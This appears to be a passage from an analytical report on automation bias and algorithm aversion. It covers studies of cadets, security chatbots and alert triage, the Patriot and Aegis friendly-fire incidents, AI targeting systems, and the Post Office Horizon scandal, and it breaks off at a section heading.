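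Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The comparison below uses the five easier aircraft, for which participants could see everything they needed to answer correctly.

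| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 trials) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592 trials) |
| Algorithm aversion: did not follow correct advice | 44.4% (229 of 516 trials) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592 trials) |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures cover only trials in which the algorithm was wrong, and they allow for differences in age, sex, skill at the task, background in AI and attitudes to it. They are about twice as high as the unadjusted figures, mainly because they exclude trials in which the algorithm was right. The unadjusted figures appear to be based on all the easy trials with advice from an algorithm (516 and 1,592), whether the advice was right or wrong. If it was wrong in half of the cadets' trials, their 20 errors come from about 258 trials, a rate of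 7.8 percent. The adjusted figures are therefore the better guide to what people do when a machine's advice is wrong.

The aversion figures are harder to interpret. On the same assumption, both groups failed to follow correct advice in about nine out of ten trials in which they received it, which is hard to believe. But Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so the 45 percent probably includes many people who had the right answer from the start. It therefore doesn't show that soldiers and civilians reject nearly half of the good advice they get.

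The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told in the survey that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still going on. This made little difference to the general public. Both groups switched almost as often for a human analyst as for the algorithm, so some of what looks like deference to machines may be a readiness to take advice from anyone.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made millions of people familiar with AI. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and earned a little course credit. They all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They were also better at the task before they got any advice, scoring 77 percent in practice against the public's 52 percent. The statistical adjustment can't remove differences that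 nobody measured, such as what sort of person applies to West Point.

The experiment also didn't test for errors of omission, such as a cadet failing to notice an enemy aircraft that the algorithm hadn't flagged, because participants who received no recommendation couldn't revise their answers.

### Why people check an accurate machine less

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of earlier experiments, found that participants made significantly more errors from relying too much on a machine (automation bias) when the machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy went up and down.

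A likely reason is that checking seldom finds a mistake. Suppose the officer takes 30 seconds to check each of the program's answers. If one answer in 20 is wrong, she finds a mistake about every ten minutes, but if one in 1,000 is wrong, finding one takes more than eight hours, and by then she may have stopped checking carefully. With a machine whose accuracy varies, she regularly sees that it can fail. Approval fatigue presumably adds to the problem.

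It may be reasonable for the officer to check less as the program improves, but this causes trouble if her employer assumes that she checks as carefully as before. Suppose the firm replaces a program that misses 5 percent of thefts with one that misses 2 percent. If the officer still caught 80 percent of what the program missed, the share of thefts that both miss would fall from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. But if the new program's reliability leads her to check less, and she catches only 10 percent of what it misses, that share rises from 1 percent to 1.8 percent.

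Lyell and Coiera also questioned a common explanation of automation bias, that people are too busy with other tasks to check the machine. They found the bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnostic one in which the machine's answer was hard to verify. They linked it to cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands. An officer with only one request to decide may still accept the program's answer if checking it means reading a 40-page contract. However, few of the studies they reviewed reported whether people with a machine made significantly more errors than people without one.

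### What training can change

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on pilots and other operators in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The cadets' results seem to conflict with this. Kahn and colleagues take them as a sign that military education and exposure to AI help.

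The two findings are easier to reconcile if we separate errors of omission from errors of commission. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same kind of flight task, with 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. She told some that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

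Students who learned about the bias followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 among those given the normal training. Neither an order to verify every instruction nor the word "Verify" on the screen next to each one made a significant difference. None of the training reduced errors of omission. This isn't surprising, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, but to catch an event the aid has missed they have to watch the gauges constantly.

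The cadet study measured only errors of commission, the kind that training had already reduced among the students. Its results are therefore consistent with the view that training fails to prevent automation bias as a whole. They also don't prove that training caused the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. A firm could reasonably expect a course on automation bias to help its officer reject some false warnings, but it has much less reason to expect her to notice a theft that the program missed.

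Adding a colleague may not help either. In a crew experiment published separately, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, to represent a co-pilot's other duties. A colleague with nothing else to do might have caught more, but most offices can't afford one.

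A sense of accountability is more promising but harder to produce. In a 1998 flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making some professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more conscientious. Some pilots also remembered seeing signals that would have supported their decision but had never appeared. An investigator who asks an officer why she followed the program may therefore get an honest but false account of the evidence she saw.

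### Bad advice from a security chatbot

Few experiments have tested how people respond to bad security advice from AI. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people who weren't security professionals to set up a laptop for working from home, with help from a chatbot. They told the participants that the study was testing how useful the chatbot was. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three of five tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the automatic screen lock.

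Eight of the 15 participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. Nobody reported suspecting deception. Participants were better at spotting bad advice on familiar topics. Most of those the chatbot told to disable the screen lock distrusted it, but most of those it told to run several antivirus programs at once thought this sounded sensible, even though such programs can interfere with one another.

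Some participants followed advice they didn't believe. One had no experience with firewalls, the filters that control a computer's network connections, and carried out the chatbot's instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another doubted the password advice but still chose a password that combined the names of an acquaintance and a pet.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, which resembles negligence, people follow the machine without looking at contrary evidence that is within easy reach. In strong automation bias, they know about the evidence but follow the machine anyway, having handed their judgement over to it. Showing the evidence more prominently can therefore help only people who haven't seen it. The participant with the firewall doesn't quite fit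 either category, since he had doubts but no evidence to set against the advice.

The study had 15 participants, too few to show how common such behaviour is. The tasks also encouraged obedience, because participants had no internet access to check the chatbot's advice and were asked in writing to configure the laptop based on it. An employee at home could search the web or phone a colleague, but an employer's instruction to use the company's chatbot might carry even more weight than a researcher's.

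The study also found cases of people trusting the chatbot too little. One participant distrusted the sound advice to encrypt the laptop because he didn't expect a chatbot to represent an employer's security policy accurately. Some scepticism about the "good" chatbot was justified, since it sometimes made things up. It advised one person to leave the screen unlocked for up to 45 minutes, and he ignored the advice.

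### Simulated analysts

In many companies, security analysts spend much of their day deciding which alerts from detection software to investigate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) examines how the software's confidence scores might affect this work. Its results come from a simulation without human analysts, which applied fixed rules to a public collection of network records, each either an attack or harmless traffic.

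The baseline rule called for investigating any record to which the software gave at least a 50 percent chance of being an attack. A second rule represented analysts who misuse the scores and act only at 70 percent or above. The third rule first corrected the scores to match the actual frequency of attacks, then set the threshold based on the consequences of errors. It also called for investigating any record with a corrected score close to 50 percent.

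The cost-based threshold comes from a simple comparison. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert has an expected cost of p × C(miss), and investigating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Investigation is the cheaper choice if

p ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so their cost-based rule uses a threshold of 1/11, or about 9 percent. With the simpler of their two detection models, the baseline rule missed 23,693 attacks, the 70 percent rule missed 32,490, and the cost-based rule missed 2,286. The cost-based rule also raised false alarms from 12,959 to 20,396.

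These large differences mostly follow from the thresholds. An analyst who investigates at 9 percent will miss fewer attacks than one who waits for 70 percent, whatever the screen looks like. With the other detection model, the second rule missed only 109 more attacks than the baseline, and its total cost was slightly lower. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose an experiment with 40 participants to test whether real analysts would act on the better scores, but have not yet run it.

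Attacks also make up more than half of the records in this collection, far more than in a real company, and the rules in the simulation don't account for the fatigue and annoyance that false alarms cause in people. The formula is still useful for recognising under-trust. At these costs, an analyst who closes an alert because it is only 20 percent likely to be an attack is making a mistake, even if the decision seems sensible to her.

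### Silence and false alarms

People also lose trust in a machine when they see it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey describe experiments in which participants could earn money by choosing between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

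This matters in security because about 98 percent of even a good program's alarms may be false, as in the earlier example of a million requests. The officer sees those mistakes but seldom sees the thefts that the program misses. She may therefore come to trust its alarms too little, even though a flagged request in that example is about 200 times more likely to be a theft than an average request. She may also come to trust the program too much when it raises no alarm.

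The officer's knowledge of the subject matters too, as it did for Lit's participants. She is likely to judge the program's advice better when it flags a supplier she has dealt with for years than when it clears a type of computer file she has never heard of.

A firm that plants test thefts to find out what its officer adds therefore needs some that the program will allow and some that it will block. It can then count how many of the allowed thefts she stops and how many of the blocked ones she releases. If it tests her only on thefts the program allows, it may conclude that she is a valuable second check even though she releases more thefts than she stops.

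## How military rules and training decide whether operators defer

An organisation can also use rules and training to decide in advance how far its staff follow a machine. Armed forces do this more openly than most employers, because they write down when operators should rely on a weapon's computer and then drill them in those rules. For decades, the US Army and the US Navy have run similar air-defence systems, Patriot on land and Aegis at sea, under nearly opposite policies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) concludes that the Army favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy favoured those of its sailors.

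### From manual identification to automatic fire

Both systems find aircraft and missiles by radar, show each one on a screen as a "track", and guide missiles to the targets the crew or the computer selects. Crews can choose how much of this the computer does.

| Level | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the tracks | Labels each track as friendly, unknown or hostile, using its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded query |
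| Automatic identification | Labels the tracks | Works from the computer's labels and decides whether to fire |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Also picks out the threatening tracks | Gives the order to fire |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at any track that meets set criteria | Watches, and can stop the engagement |

The main difference is at the second level, where Patriot has a single mode for automatic identification, while an Aegis crew can separately switch on the coded queries, the labelling, and the removal of false tracks caused by things like bad weather.

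The coded query is called identification friend or foe (IFF). The system sends a signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers it. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, or friendly with a broken transmitter.

A person is in the loop at the first three levels and on the loop at the fourth, but the difference between semi-automatic and automatic can be small. MIT Technology Review notes that Patriot's screen displays the computer's conclusions as icons. An operator with a few seconds and no other source of information can do little except agree with the icon. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

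### How automatic mode became the default

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it can confuse friendly aircraft with threats. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

This changed with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to control each step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war, although there were already reasons for caution. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In a 1992 report quoted in the AI Incident Database, the General Accounting Office found that a battery at Dhahran had failed to intercept a Scud because of a software error that grew the longer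 the system ran.

Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. By 2002 the Army's manual made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that crews have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile.

Training reinforced the rule, and Army investigators later criticised it for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. The Army certified crews on the same fixed routines they had practised, so both the Army and the crews could believe the crews were ready for combat. After the Gulf War the Army also shortened the training and put less experienced people in the crews. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some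 of their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), the Army also had test results showing that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but it did not include this warning in the crews' training or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

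### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The track met every criterion for such a missile, so they fired.

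Each piece of evidence had a flaw that the crew couldn't see. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

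The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had also concentrated on recognising threats, with little on false alarms.

The crew had about a minute according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley. They might have used a minute to ask the neighbouring battery about the track, but in ten seconds they could hardly have done more than act on what the screen showed. US Central Command found that they had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported.

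Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In the next incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes he only wanted the crews to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot. The director either didn't know that a launcher made ready would fire automatically or forgot it under pressure.

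In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The U.S. Army said nobody was hurt.

### Who was to blame

The *Washington Post* reported in December 2004, in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that a military investigation had attributed the loss of the F/A-18 to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley, who led a later Army study of the incidents, thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board and Hawley may both be right, since the director may have had a chance to stop the missile even though his training made him unlikely to take it.

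The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, looked beyond the crews and identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's rules had it operate largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

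It also judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A fair account of the automatic mode has to weigh these interceptions against the deaths of the three airmen.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile. American Patriot batteries shot down two of these aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. They fired on only 11 targets in all, so 18 percent of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. As with spies and thieves, the base rate explains the difference, because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that even rare errors made up a large share of engagements.

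### The USS Vincennes

The Navy's instructions for Aegis give more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that the IFF equipment may well be faulty, and advises having as many aircraft as possible look at a contact that doesn't answer. If there is no time for that, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. A crew can therefore distrust the machine and still be quick to fire. Under this instruction, a crew without time to check would have treated the silent Tornado as hostile too.

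On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported it as military and descending, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The crew were under extreme stress. They were already fighting Iranian vessels, they had been warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The part played by their attitude to the machine is less clear. The 2024 study says they did not seem to recognise what Aegis was showing them. In their 2026 paper on West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues say instead that the crew rejected the system's output, and use the case to show the harm algorithm aversion can do.

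The difference between misreading a machine's data and rejecting it matters because people can reject only what they have noticed. A sailor who misreads a screen may trust the machine completely. Navy research on decisions under stress pointed to the design of the Aegis display and to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already expects. If that is right, the Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion, but it is still good evidence that a crew with correct data and a policy of relying on human judgement can kill civilians by mistake.

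### What the comparison can prove

The Patriot story alone supports the claim that policy affects whether operators defer. The Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode, then made it the default and taught them to trust it. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade the batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again in that war. The crews and equipment were largely the same as a few days earlier, so the new rule is the obvious explanation, though Hawley notes that no more ballistic missiles came either. The West Point cadets also followed advice more often when told that its source had been extensively tested.

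The comparison can't show which policy is safer overall. It rests on three mistaken shootdowns by two systems with different missions, 15 years apart, and nobody has published how many correct decisions crews made under each policy. The Navy manual that expresses such distrust of IFF dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is uncertain how much of that attitude the ship's crew had learned. The Air Force's ban prevented Patriot from shooting down another friendly aircraft by itself, but Hawley doubts that crews could have obtained permission in time to stop a ballistic missile.

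A better test would put similar crews through the same simulated attacks under both policies. Some attacks would involve many missiles and few friendly aircraft, and others the reverse. Each policy would probably do better in some of them. Although Hawley criticises Patriot, he thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, because people who intervene too often could be overwhelmed.

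Deference can also be the right rule in peacetime. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots being catapulted off an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy prefers human judgement in air defence, but during a launch the computer does one well-understood task and no enemy is trying to confuse it.

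### Twenty people in place of 2,000

Armed forces now face the same choice with targeting software such as the American Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

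The figure comes from a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco, Kahn's co-author on the Patriot study. It compares two organisations about 20 years apart, so Maven may not account for all of the difference. Better communications and sensors could also have made many jobs unnecessary. The comparison covers how much the two groups could do and how fast, but not how often either chose a wrong target.

If 20 people do produce the same output, they have about one hundredth of the working time to spend on each target. They may still check each one as carefully, because many of the 2,000 were support staff, and perhaps most of their hours went on collecting and passing on information that Maven now handles. But a smaller staff has fewer people who might notice something odd. A clerk, for example, might remember that a building on the list used to be a school.

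US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. According to Kahn and colleagues, who rely on press reporting, the system gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them. They consider such software a key part of how American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

This account establishes very little about human review. Commanders reportedly made the decisions, but "minutes" describes how fast the information reached them, and they may have taken more or less time to decide. The account doesn't include how many proposed targets they rejected, or how many of those they approved were mistakes. Without such figures, neither critics nor the Pentagon can show whether officers approved targets by reflex.

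The formal rules also leave open whether operators will defer to the machine. American policy requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Hawley recalls that air-defence systems had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials would declare that a system met it even if the operator was little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

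### Lavender and the accepted level of confidence

There is a dispute about how much military rules shaped Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. Lavender searches large databases for suspected combatants and helps generate recommendations about whom to attack. The first reports claimed that officers had only seconds to review each target before a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong. Citing later reporting by Dwoskin (2024), they say that Lavender's use instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

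They don't offer another figure for the length of a review, so the actual time remains unclear. Their correction also changes who would be responsible for errors. If officers had only seconds, the obvious remedy is to give them longer. But suppose that commanders accept anyone whom the system rates as 80 percent likely to be a combatant, and that the ratings are accurate. One in five of the people with that rating would then be misidentified. An officer could study such a file for an hour, find nothing new in it, and still approve the strike, because the rule tells him that 80 percent is enough. (The 80 percent is an invented figure.)

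### An order to trust a system too much

The same reasoning applies to Patriot. Suppose its computer recognises every anti-radiation missile but also mistakes one in every 20,000 friendly flights for a missile. Over 41,000 friendly flights, it would raise about two false alarms. If the enemy fired 100 such missiles in that time, about 98 percent of the alarms would be genuine, and an order to fire immediately might save many crews. If the enemy fired only one, two of the three alarms would be false, and the same order would destroy two friendly aircraft for every missile. The computer is equally accurate in both cases, so a commander can't choose the right rule from its accuracy alone.

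Obeying the order in the second war isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias, because the operator may have had no better evidence, no time to look for it and no permission to wait. One way to find the fault is to imagine an unbiased operator who follows his instructions exactly. If he would still have shot down the Tornado, replacing the real operator or training him about bias would not have prevented it. In that case, the order, the criteria in the computer or the information the operator receives has to change.

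Similarly, Kahn and colleagues usually attribute excessive reliance on such systems to human error, but make an exception where an organisation's own procedures tell operators to carry out recommendations without critical thinking. The Army's policy was worse than an honest misjudgement, because its tests had already revealed classification errors. The people who set the policy could have looked up those results, but the crews had to trust the computer without knowing about them.

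In 2006 the Army tested a Patriot upgrade meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq, along with a new command post to supervise firing decisions. Hawley reports that crews in the test still fired on friendly aircraft far too often, and that their training had again put completing the course ahead of reaching the required skill. By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching operators to question its labels, but it had not made their training much longer.

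An organisation has to know how accurate its system is in conditions like those of the next war before it can tell operators how much to trust it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, and the respondents broadly agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute behind the survey, write that the Pentagon's early military algorithms failed where the data was dirtiest and the testing fell short. Commanders who have only the developer's figures can't tell whether they are ordering operators to trust a system too much or too little.

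## When a computer's output is believed over a person

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most about a minute to decide whether their computer was right. Investigators at the British Post Office had months, and courts could correct them. Yet for more than a decade they used evidence from an accounting system called Horizon to accuse people who ran local branches of stealing money that often had never gone missing. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Some American detectives have since made a similar mistake, arresting people because a facial recognition program picked out their photographs.

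### From a shortfall to a conviction

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. It recorded each sale or payment at the counter and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall.

Jo Hamilton ran a Post Office branch in a Hampshire village. By her account, she once followed the helpline's instructions for correcting a shortfall of about £2,000 and saw it double. Her contract made her pay for losses she caused by carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded whatever shortfall its accounting system, Horizon, showed. The helpline often told subpostmasters that nobody else had this problem. They also had to declare their accounts correct at the end of each period to keep trading, so someone who couldn't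 pay might sign figures she didn't believe. Hamilton did, which exposed her to a charge of false accounting.

In England a private organisation can bring a criminal prosecution. The Post Office used its own investigators and lawyers, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also decided whom to charge. Its investigator reported that he had found no evidence of theft by Hamilton. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, then dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay about £36,000. The Court of Appeal later found that the Post Office had refused to accept any plea that blamed the computer.

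An auditor, an investigator and a prosecutor might all agree that a branch had lost money, but their agreement added little evidence, because the auditor had compared the cash with Horizon's figure and the other two relied on the auditor. None of them had to find out where the money had gone.

Most of the people harmed never went to court. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* gives a total of about £1.73 billion in compensation by 30 September 2026 to more than 14,000 claimants, many times the number prosecuted. Many had used savings or loans to repay shortfalls.

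### Who knew about the faults

Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors in Horizon. One fault could cause a branch to record the same transfer more than once. The engineers knew about it by 2000, and it persisted until 2006. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, although the Post Office denied this for years.

In autumn 2010, staff from both companies discussed another fault, which had affected about 60 branches. A note of their meeting listed the risks of making it public, including the effect on court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures. Soon afterwards a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The fault was in a newer version of Horizon, so it can't have caused her shortfall. But her defence was that Horizon might be unreliable, and the jury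 never heard about the meeting. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would discourage others from blaming the system.

In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that its expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to disclose faults he knew about in the Horizon accounting system. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting people on Horizon's figures, but it didn't tell most of those already convicted what Clarke had found.

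The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, summarises his findings on the victims in *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). He calls their ordeal "disastrous". Some had to repay small sums, while others went to prison. In the full volume, Williams concluded that a number of senior and junior Post Office employees knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that the system's data was always accurate.

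His findings on who was responsible will come in the rest of the report. According to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026), participants learned that it would appear no earlier than September 2026, and probably later. The police are waiting for it before they recommend charges. The report may show how many investigators knew of the faults. An investigator who didn't know made a different mistake from a manager who did, and a numerical example can isolate the investigator's mistake.

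### What a shortfall proves

Suppose that in one year 10 thefts cause shortfalls at branches and software faults cause 20 false shortfalls. (These figures are invented.) Someone who knows only that a branch has a shortfall should put the chance of theft at 10 in 30, or one in three. An investigator who assumes that the software has no faults leaves out the 20 false shortfalls and is certain that the cause was theft.

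Further evidence should change the odds according to Bayes' rule:

odds of theft afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if theft) / P(evidence if fault)

Before the denial, the odds that a subpostmaster is a thief are 10 to 20, or 0.5. Suppose nine in ten thieves deny the theft, and so does every innocent subpostmaster. A denial then lowers the odds to 0.5 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.45, a probability of 31 percent. An investigator was right to give little weight to one denial, because nearly all thieves deny it too. Other evidence could have changed the odds much more.

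| What the investigator learns | Thefts that fit | False shortfalls that fit | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a shortfall | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| The subpostmaster denies theft | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| She had phoned for help about shortfalls before anyone accused her | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| Her bank account has large unexplained deposits | 5 | 1 | 83% |

The third line matters because a thief has good reason not to draw attention to missing money. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, phoned the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000 and won, leaving him with legal costs of more than £300,000. If an investigator starts by assuming that faults are impossible, the odds of theft are infinite, and no number of phone calls can lower them.

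The denials of hundreds of subpostmasters should have carried more weight than the denial of one. Many had long and honest careers, and people who had never met gave the same account of the same software. The number of shortfalls was also informative. If discovered thefts had averaged 10 a year before the new system, chance alone would produce 30 or more in a year only about once in four million years.

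The Post Office could have argued that a better system detects thefts the old paper accounts missed. It could also have suspected some thieves of copying an excuse from the newspapers, though this can't explain denials made before the first press reports in 2009. Somebody had to trace individual shortfalls to their cause to tell whether detection had improved or the software was faulty. If software faults caused two thirds of the shortfalls, and an engineer could always recognise a fault, the chance of examining five shortfalls and finding no fault would be (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4 percent. The Post Office hired independent accountants, Second Sight, to look into cases in 2012, but ended their work in 2015.

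Until then, the Post Office had mostly handled each dispute separately, and how it settled them made Horizon look better. A subpostmaster who repaid a shortfall appeared to accept the debt, and a guilty plea seemed to confirm the figures. Managers could then cite the convictions as evidence that the system was reliable. They also had a reason to prefer Horizon's figures, because figures from a standard system are easier to defend to outsiders than a subpostmaster's word.

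### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made the denials still harder to prove. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had once placed the burden of proof on anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, explained in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that they had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly, and that any fault had not affected the record.

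In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69. According to Mason's *Evidence from computers*, the Commission believed the section served "no useful purpose" and wanted courts to presume that "mechanical instruments" had been in order unless there was evidence to the contrary. It expected this presumption to cover computers. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the change took effect in 2000, just as the Post Office was starting to prosecute people using Horizon data.

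The Commission had practical reasons. Few witnesses could vouch for every part of a large network, especially someone else's, and the Commission thought most computer errors would be obvious or come from typing mistakes. Mason gives an example that shows the weakness in this reasoning. A bank customer bought a fish supper in Ayrshire, but his statement recorded a purchase in Devon, 450 miles away. The error was obvious to him, but a court would have had only his word against the bank's record.

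The presumption doesn't formally change who must prove guilt. A defendant has to produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then show that the computer was reliable. Mason argues that in practice the presumption has reversed the burden of proof. A subpostmaster had a screen and some printouts, while Fujitsu had the log of known errors. Misra's lawyers applied to the court for more of Fujitsu's records, which might have contained evidence of a fault, but she needed such evidence to get them, and the application failed.

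The courts reversed their view of Horizon after 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls and that the original system had not been remotely robust. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions it reviewed. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as an undeniable loss and left defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. It upheld the other three convictions because Horizon's figures had not been essential to them. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

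### Whether to change the rule

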